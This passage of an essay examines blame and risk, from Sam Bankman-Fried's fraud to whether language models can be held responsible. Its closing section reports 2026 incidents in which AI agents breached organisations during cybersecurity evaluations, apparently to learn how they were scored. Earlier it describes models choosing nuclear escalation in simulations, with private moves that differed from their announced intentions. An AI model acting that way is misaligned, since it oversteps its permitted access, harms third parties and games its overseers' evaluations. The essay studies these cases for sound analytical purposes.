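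Calling the gambling Bankman-Fried's nature is in some tension with blaming him for it. If he could not help treating every rule as a bet, people might have good reason to confine him but less reason to resent him, a stance Strawson called the objective attitude. But Kaplan need not have meant that Bankman-Fried could not help it. A cruel man who acts in character is still to blame, as long as he can recognise a reason to stop and act on it. Kaplan also said that Bankman-Fried "knew it was wrong" and regretted only having made a very bad bet on not getting caught.

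An optimiser might regret a miscalculation or the bad luck of losing a good bet, but Kaplan was looking for remorse about the crimes. He said that Bankman-Fried had expressed sorrow for the customers' losses but "never a word of remorse for the commission of terrible crimes" (BBC, 2024). In his statement to the court, Bankman-Fried spoke of his mistakes, and by White's account he meant declaring bankruptcy and giving up control of FTX. Those were mistakes about how to keep the company going. Even if he had kept it going, the customers would still have had a complaint, because he had lied to them about where their money was.

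### The appeal

Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that Kaplan should have let him show the jury that FTX had enough assets to repay everyone. On 12 June 2026, three judges of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit unanimously upheld the conviction. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes their ruling that prosecutors "did not need to prove intent to cause economic loss". He had defrauded the customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it. The judges relied partly on *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that using an important lie to get someone into a deal can be fraud even if the liar does not mean to leave them poorer.

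An optimiser can't defend a fraud by showing that the bet had a positive expected value for its victims. Suppose a manager lies to a customer to get $10,000 and puts it in an investment with an expected value of $12,000, intending to hand over all the proceeds. The customer gains $2,000 in expectation but loses the chance to refuse the bet, which he might have done if he were more risk-averse than the manager. A pure optimiser values that choice only for its effects.

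A good result does not undo the fraud either. At sentencing, Kaplan compared Bankman-Fried to a thief who bets his loot in Las Vegas and pays his victims back from his winnings. Alameda had put $500 million into the AI company Anthropic, and White reports that this investment substantially helped to fund repayments to customers. Those repayments depended on how markets moved after FTX failed, so they are little evidence of whether he had treated the customers fairly. Someone who judges acts by their actual consequences would still have to count them in favour of what he did.

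In February 2026, Bankman-Fried asked for a new trial without a lawyer's help. He tried to withdraw the request in April. Kaplan refused to let him withdraw it and rejected it on its merits, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rejected unanimously*. Bankman-Fried has also asked President Trump for a pardon.

On 10 September, Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to hear his case (Varona, 2026, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*). He argues in his petition that prosecutors suggested to the jury that customers had lost heavily, while the defence could not show that they would get their money back. He also calls the order to forfeit $11 billion an unconstitutional fine. His complaint about the evidence has some force, since jurors who hear about losses may punish a defendant for them even if the charge does not require any. But he accepts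 that losses are irrelevant to this kind of fraud, so winning on the evidence complaint would not make a favourable bet a defence. The court should decide later in 2026 whether to take the case, according to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). He is currently eligible for release in 2044.

### Blame for adopting a rule

Bankman-Fried knew what he had told his customers, and he hid the transfers, which suggests that he knew they would object. Concealment alone does not show that he saw their objection as a reason to stop, because an optimiser will hide anything it expects others to prevent. In a 2023 column in the Jamaica Gleaner, the law professor Eric Posner describes Bankman-Fried's habit of giving an expected value even to keeping a promise to attend a meeting, for instance by estimating the probability that the meeting would bring in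 revenue. An agent who could see nothing more in a promise would be like Todd and Tognazzini's Tony, who could not see one person's pain as a reason. But Bankman-Fried understood promises well enough to rely on other people's trust in his own. He may have given them too little weight, but that is different from being unable to recognise them.

Bankman-Fried could also follow a rule without calculating each case. He told Cowen that he had once spent six months trying to eat less meat by deciding at each meal. Every day he thought about the vegetarian food for a few minutes and then got a steak and cheese sandwich. One evening, when he happened to be eating tofu, a friend asked if he was a vegetarian. He said yes, although he had eaten a burger for lunch, and he told Cowen he had not eaten meat since that evening. He saw no objection to eating animals that had lived happily, but he applied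 the rule to them too because he did not want to work out at dinner how each animal had lived.

Hooker recommends this kind of rule to consequentialists, and Bankman-Fried could have adopted a similar one about customers' deposits. It would have been much harder to keep when Alameda needed billions of dollars. Still, the example counts against any claim that he could decide only by expected value.

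If Bankman-Fried had nothing left to decide once he had accepted risk-neutrality and made his estimates, the argument that optimisers only compute would shift blame to an earlier decision, such as adopting the rule. He could not have made that decision by calculation alone, because calculating which attitude to risk is better already requires an attitude to risk. A risk-neutral agent who considers becoming cautious will see that he would give up games worth 1.02 Earths for a certain 1. An agent with r(p) = p² who considers becoming risk-neutral will see that he would accept games he now values at 0.52. Each would therefore prefer to keep the attitude he has.

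Bankman-Fried may never have chosen his outlook at a particular moment. His mother is a well-known consequentialist, and he may have absorbed much of it at home. Watson would make allowances for someone whose upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard to learn better, but Bankman-Fried's parents were both Stanford law professors, and he had plenty of chances to hear other views. Ten months before FTX collapsed, he heard one of the best objections to his rule from Cowen, answered it, and kept the rule. People can be responsible for an outlook they never chose if they have understood the case against it and could have given it up.

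That does not make it wrong to be risk-neutral. A person who gambles only with his own savings may be foolish, but he wrongs nobody. Bankman-Fried risked customers' deposits, and the customers had not agreed to the risk. The player in Cowen's game would similarly be staking the lives of everyone on Earth on his own attitude to risk. Anyone who adopts a decision rule must also decide whose money and lives he may apply it to, and others can blame him for getting that wrong even if they don't object to the rule. Bankman-Fried could reconsider that question each time he moved customers' money, unlike a program whose designers have fixed both its attitude to risk and what it may stake.

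## Language models that trade off lives and whether they can be blamed

Developers train a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to predict text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Any preferences it has come out of that training, whereas a chess program's designers write down what it should value. Researchers therefore have to study a language model's choices to find out whether it is an optimiser.

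### Working out a utility function from choices

For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked which event each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, because a model may favour whichever option comes first. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 events, so they asked about roughly 9,000 that seemed likely to be informative. Here, "prefers" means only that a model picks an event more often.

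They then looked for numbers that would explain the answers. Each event gets an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the bell curve. If the average for *x* is 1 higher than for *y*, and the square root is also 1, the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the best-fitting numbers correctly predicted 92.0% of the preferences that the researchers had kept out of the fitting. For a program that answered at random, the figure was 50.3%.

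An optimiser must also weigh probabilities and act on its values, and Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that models do both. Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at the average utility of its results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time, whereas an optimiser would always name it.

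The best-known result concerns lives. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* people there:

U(N) = a ln N + b

The number of American lives the model treats as equal to one Japanese life is the *N* at which the American curve reaches the Japanese value for one person. For GPT-4o, this was about 10. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani lives, although asking it directly might produce a denial of any such preference. These rates compare lives across groups, so they are not values of *k*.

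Under this curve, small changes in utility can change such rates a lot. If *a* is 1 for both countries and saving one Japanese person scores 2.3 more than saving one American, the rate is about 10 to 1. With a gap of 1.6, it would be only about 5 to 1. The curve also differs from a pure optimiser's, because going from 10 lives to 100 adds no more utility than going from 1 to 10. An agent with this curve would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and an even chance of saving one or a hundred, although the gamble saves 50.5 people on average.

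### How well the preferences hold up

Researchers can assign utilities to almost any system that answers questions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model must answer with a single token (a word or part of one), it selects the token exactly as a standard economic model of noisy choice describes. Every such model therefore has a utility for each option on a given list. Utilities that stay much the same when irrelevant parts of the question change are better evidence that the model values something.

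Language models often don't trade off lives. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that Mazeika's main findings did not replicate when a model could answer that it was indifferent. If a model that valued all lives equally could only answer A or B, it would still have to pick one, and a slight bias would look like a preference. Mazeika has also said that the exchange rates between lives move much closer to 1 when models reason before they answer.

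Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, let five models reason before choosing and put the same choices inside different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was about 2.5 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, it was 3.7 times. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur, but it did so for none of them when writing a news article.

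Defenders of fitted utilities can treat some inconsistency in a model's choices as noise. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, then in the simplest noisy models it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that models' preferences remained intransitive even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. A breach of the 80% rule counts against a single scale with equal noise for every outcome, but it does not by itself refute Mazeika's version, in which the rule can fail because some outcomes may have more noise than others.

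The preferences may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Other models judged the work without knowing the prize. Work written for an outcome the writer ranked high won 51.2% of comparisons against work written for an outcome it ranked low, which is no better than chance. Urging a model to do its best raised its win rate to 76.8%.

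If a person said they would rather save Japanese lives than American ones, but worked no harder to save either, we would doubt that they cared. A language model may still follow its ranking when someone asks it to choose between patients, because that task resembles the experiment. So the fitted utilities are a reason to test a model before it allocates anything important, but they do not show that it pursues the outcomes it ranks higher when it does other tasks. Current models look like rough optimisers within some tasks, with values that partly depend on the task.

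### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested what models do when their choices have consequences within a game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the crisis, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

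New Scientist reported that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Payne writes that strategic nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely. No model gave way or withdrew, though models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating.

Some of the models' reasons concerned what the opponent would think. One model wrote that the other side "may interpret our signal as weakness, which we can exploit". Payne says the models produced such assessments unprompted. But the game required them to assess the opponent on every turn, though not to plan to exploit its mistakes.

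Deadlines greatly changed the results. Claude won all its games against rivals when there was no deadline, but only a third when there was one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and three-quarters of those with one. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced defeat at a deadline. The two behaviours can be consistent, because an agent that will otherwise lose everything on a fixed date has less to lose by gambling. But anyone who had tested that model only without deadlines would have badly underestimated its willingness to launch such an attack.

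The games are weak evidence of what these models would do with real weapons, because a model trained on many stories about war may only be continuing such a story. All three models also have stronger successors, and the newest models that Trhlik and Zhou tested date from the first half of 2026, so these results may not hold for the leading systems of late 2026.

### A formula for blame

Suppose a language model did control something dangerous and people died. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, offer a way to calculate how much an agent is to blame for an outcome. They need only a causal model, which describes what depends on what, together with probabilities and a utility function. They compare the agent's act *a* with an alternative *a′* by asking how much more likely *a* made the outcome:

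δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′))

They then reduce the blame if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blame = δ × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The extra cost is zero if the alternative was no more costly. Whoever applies the formula chooses *N*, which must be larger than the cost of any available act. A larger *N* makes cost matter less. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest score, from 0 to 1, that any alternative gives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself, Bob's score for Tom's death is close to 0 when *N* is small enough.

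Assume that the dam keeper would lose nothing by either option and that a collapse would not reach the village. Opening the gates raises the probability of the villagers' deaths from 0 to 1, so he scores 1 for those deaths. Keeping the gates shut raises the probability of 50,000 deaths in the city from 0 to 0.01, so he would score 0.01 for those deaths, even if the dam then collapsed.

These scores measure how much an act contributed to one outcome, not which option is worse. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare this to a prosecutor deciding what to charge someone with. Multiplying each score by the number of people gives the expected deaths, 100 and 500, but the definition doesn't include that step. A keeper with k = 1 can accept a score of 1 for the villagers and still say he did the right thing.

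The formula can use probabilities other than the keeper's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading a warning about patients with heart disease. They think we should judge him by the probability he would have assigned if he had read the warning. The same applies to a program whose developer never checked its forecasts, although the developer may then be the one who should have known.

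Their separate definition of intention explains why the keeper does not intend the villagers' deaths. They ask whether he would still have a reason to open the gates if a particular result were going to happen anyway. The table gives each option's utility as minus the expected deaths, for a keeper with k = 1.

| | Open the gates | Keep them shut |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | −100 | −500 |
| If the villagers will die either way | −100 | −600 |
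| If the city is safe either way | −100 | 0 |

If the villagers were going to die anyway, he would still open the gates, so he is not opening them in order to kill anyone. If the city were safe anyway, he would leave the gates shut, so he intends to protect the city. The villagers' deaths are therefore an unintended side effect, although he is certain they will happen and scores 1 for them.

The result of this test depends on how someone draws the causal model, and the calculation cannot determine which model is right. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless it hits a man on a loop of track. If the model treats hitting the man and killing him as separate events, the agent who diverts the trolley counts as intending only to hit him, but if it treats them as one event, the agent counts as intending to kill him. A defender of the Hiroshima bombing could use the first kind of model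 to argue that Truman intended only the shock.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also say that they set aside free will and assume that agents always have choices. Their formula therefore scores any program for which someone supplies the inputs, but it cannot show that the program is something people can blame. It also gives a killer a score of 0 if someone else would certainly have killed the victim, even if he meant to kill. This resembles the excuse, familiar from Vietnam, that a replacement would have done the same.

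### Values that came from the makers

Several philosophers argue that a machine cannot be blamed because its values are not its own. Patrick Hew argued in 2014 that a machine could deserve praise only if its rules and the process that supplies them did not come entirely from humans. He thought no foreseeable technology would meet this condition, so humans would keep all the responsibility. Simon Courtenage, who compares intelligent machines with collectives such as companies, also argues that machines are not responsible when their makers supplied their aims.

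Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä gave a more detailed version in 2019. They draw on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who imagines an easygoing academic, Beth, and her driven colleague Ann. Brainwashers secretly give Beth all of Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and is glad to, but Mele thinks the values are not really hers, because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to form and revise them. Hakli and Mäkelä say a robot would be in Beth's position even if it had every ability a moral agent needs, since its engineers gave it its values.

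The best reply is that people, like machines, don't choose their first values. Parents and teachers supply them before a child can judge them, and we still blame adults for what they do. Hakli and Mäkelä can answer that a child's judgement develops along with the values, so the adult can come to reject them. But then responsibility depends on whether an agent can examine and change its values now, and a machine might be able to do that whatever its history.

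Language models only partly fit Hew's account. No engineer appears to have decided that GPT-4o should rank Japanese lives above American ones. The ranking probably came from text written by millions of people and from later training meant for other purposes. The lack of intent does not make the ranking GPT-4o's own, just as an unnoticed prejudice does not become a considered conviction because nobody taught it on purpose. OpenAI therefore cannot answer for the ranking by giving reasons for choosing it, but once researchers had published the ranking, OpenAI could be asked why it had left it in place or what it had done to change it.

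A developer's power to rewrite a model is better evidence for the argument. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model on the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its answers matched the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions before the training and 90.6% afterwards. Like Beth, the model changed without anyone having to persuade it, and the developer could have changed it back the next day. Adults can at least argue with people who want to change their minds. As long as a company can replace a model's values without giving it a reason, the company is responsible for the values it leaves in place. This argument depends on how companies control present models, so it does not rule out that some machine could be to blame.

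### Acting for moral reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons could not act for the right reasons even if they always hit the right targets. They compare such a weapon to a racist soldier who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity and joins a just war to do it. He obeys every rule and kills only enemy fighters, but something still seems wrong with sending him. A machine has no hatred, but they think it is like him in that a target's moral legitimacy is never its reason for acting.

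One reply draws on Nomy Arpaly's account of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes he ought to turn him in. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he responds to Jim's humanity, even though he does not recognise it as a moral reason. On this view, an agent must respond to the features that make an act right, but does not need the concept of rightness. If a program spared a man because he was surrendering, and would not have done so otherwise, it would share part of what makes Huck praiseworthy. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can object that Huck cares about Jim, whereas the program only detects a surrender, but they then need to explain what caring adds to a stable pattern of responses.

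The argument is also weaker for blame than for praise. The racist soldier ignores moral reasons that he could have acted on, so we can blame him for what he does. A machine that could never act on them would be exempt from blame, as a small child is. Blame therefore depends on a machine's ability to respond to moral reasons, even if it fails to do so in a particular case.

Recent experiments suggest that language models respond to some moral reasons, but erratically. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). The models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. They also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question asked whether to refrain from an act instead of whether to do it. The wording of a question is not a moral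 reason, so an agent whose verdict depends on it lacks the understandable pattern of responses to reasons that Fischer and Ravizza require. However, people are also sensitive to wording, and we still hold some of them responsible for their choices.

In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, models did worse work when winning a competition would fund something harmful. That work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause. This looks like a response to a moral reason, though the models might have reacted to familiar warning signs without taking account of the people who would suffer. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid.

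A model may give the right answer only because its training data contained similar answers. Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this the facsimile problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026). They recommend testing models on unfamiliar cases that superficially resemble familiar ones. For example, a man donating sperm so that his infertile son can have a child raises moral questions, but it is not incest, and a model that condemned it as incest would be matching words. If a model identified the real concerns across many such cases, its answers would be harder to dismiss as imitation, though the test would still not show whether those concerns mattered to it.

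On this evidence, language models are much closer than Deep Blue to recognising moral reasons, since they can explain why a hostage's life matters more than a game. It is less clear that these explanations control what the models do. The case for blaming a model is weak until researchers find that moral reasons reliably change its conduct.

### Feeling and punishment

Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral zombies* (2021) that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they do not feel. She compares them to the zombies in philosophical thought experiments, which behave exactly like people but experience nothing. In her view, only a being that has felt pain and pleasure can understand what it is to cause them, so an algorithm does not know what it is doing when it hurts someone.

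Some of this knowledge seems possible without the experience. People can understand that killing is wrong without having died, and a person born unable to feel physical pain can understand that hitting people is wrong. Véliz can answer that such a person has been lonely or afraid, and can use that suffering to understand other people's pain, whereas a system that had never felt anything would have no experience to draw on. This is a good answer, but it assumes that moral understanding has to start from the agent's own experience. A defender of machine responsibility could say that a zombie that predicted suffering accurately, gave it great weight and changed course to prevent it would understand enough to be answerable.

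Companies are another difficulty for Véliz, because French, List and Pettit think a company can be to blame even though it feels nothing itself. She could reply that a company acts through people who do feel, some of whom will be ashamed of what it did. A language model does not act through people in this way. The comparison therefore supports the claim that machines can be responsible only if a company's responsibility comes from its structure alone, and Velasquez and French disagree about whether it does.

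Whether a program can feel matters most for punishment. Sparrow argued that nobody could hold an autonomous weapon responsible because nobody could make it suffer. If nothing is good or bad for a program, deleting it does not punish it. Others can reduce an optimiser's utility by blocking its aims, but that is a setback for the program only in the sense that losing a game was a setback for Deep Blue. It would not satisfy relatives who wanted the program to suffer for a death.

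Daniel Tigard replied in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) that holding someone responsible involves more than making them suffer. He uses Shoemaker's distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability to argue that people could hold machines responsible in some of these ways without pretending machines are human. They could ask a system to explain itself, treat its conduct as evidence of how it tends to act, and correct or restrict it after it does harm. People respond to each other in these ways too, and often care more about an honest explanation and a changed habit than about making the wrongdoer suffer.

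Tigard's proposal is practical, but it may be responsibility in name only, since people could take all of his measures while holding what Strawson called the objective attitude. The measures would come closer to holding the system responsible if it could understand the complaint and change because of it. A language model can apologise, but it may give the same harmful answer to the next user, because a conversation does not ordinarily alter the trained model. If the developer then retrains it, the developer has responded to the complaint, rather than the model.

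### Whose attitude to risk a machine should have

Even if a machine cannot be blamed, someone has to choose how it treats risk. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), Johanna Thoma treats such a machine as a moral proxy, which acts on behalf of humans. She calls the question of which humans it acts for the moral proxy problem. They might be the individual users, or the designers and regulators who decide how every copy behaves.

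Whether a machine can be blamed can change what it should do. For example, a rescue program might have to choose between saving one person for certain and taking a 50% chance of saving three.

| | One rescue | 1,000 separate rescues |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe option | 1 saved | 1,000 saved |
| Take the risky option | 0 or 3 saved | Almost certainly 1,350–1,650 saved |

A rescuer who chooses once between saving one life for certain and a 50% chance of saving three may reasonably prefer the safe option. By Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², the risky option is worth 0.5² × 3 = 0.75 lives, which is less than 1. But a designer who sets the policy for 1,000 such rescues is choosing between saving 1,000 lives and saving about 1,500, and would prefer the risky policy even if they were just as cautious. So the user and the designer can disagree about a single rescue even if they have the same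 attitude to risk.

This seems to favour the designer, since more people survive, but the averages are reliable only if the rescues succeed or fail independently. Copies of one program make the same mistakes. If they all estimate the chance of success at 50% when it is really 20%, the risky policy will save about 600 people instead of 1,500. A designer who considers this may have reasons for caution that no single user has.

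Letting users decide is also difficult because the program would have to work out each user's attitude to risk from what they say. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that language models' estimates of a person's preferences about flights, rented flats and hotel rooms could not all come from one utility function. A model that gives conflicting estimates of what someone would pay for a hotel room is unlikely to predict correctly how that person would gamble with lives. Designers would find it easier to set the attitude themselves. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, researchers trained a chosen level of risk aversion into a model and then recovered it accurately from choices the model had not seen in training.

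Whoever sets the program's attitude to risk is responsible for that choice. A company that fixes it for everyone makes a decision much like the generals' decision about civilian deaths. If the company lets users adjust the setting, it shares responsibility with them, although it still chooses the range and the default. The people most affected may be neither designers nor users. A patient awaiting rescue did not buy the program, just as the villagers below the dam did not appoint the keeper, so the user's or designer's attitude to risk is not enough to justify gambling with the patient's life.

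### Who answered for the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August, the same day that METR, which evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them.

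That finding explains the attack but doesn't justify it. Hugging Face could reasonably ask why an evaluation had put its systems at risk, and only people at OpenAI could answer. If any one of the 700 agents had held back, the others would probably have gone on, so each agent scores close to 0 for blame by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed the same problem with fishermen who together empty a sea, and suggested also scoring the group as a single agent. The agents as a group would then score close to 1, but a group of programs is no easier to hold to account than one program. OpenAI's score depends on how likely it should have considered such an attack before running the evaluation.

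Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that people had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest evaluation was in April. Reuters reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. People who make a mistake in setting up an evaluation are responsible for it, and Anthropic attributed the mistake to them. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and stopped more of it in September, after disclosing that its agents had also probed US government sites.

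By September both companies had reason to expect such behaviour. The formula uses the probability an agent should have had, and the July reports had raised that probability, so ignorance is a weaker excuse after the second incident than after the first. The companies' openness counts in their favour, but they mostly chose what to disclose and which activities to pause.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. On 30 September, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating several AI companies. Axios reported that the commission had begun its investigation before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House that no court can enforce. It provides for internal controls,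 an outside auditor and a board committee.
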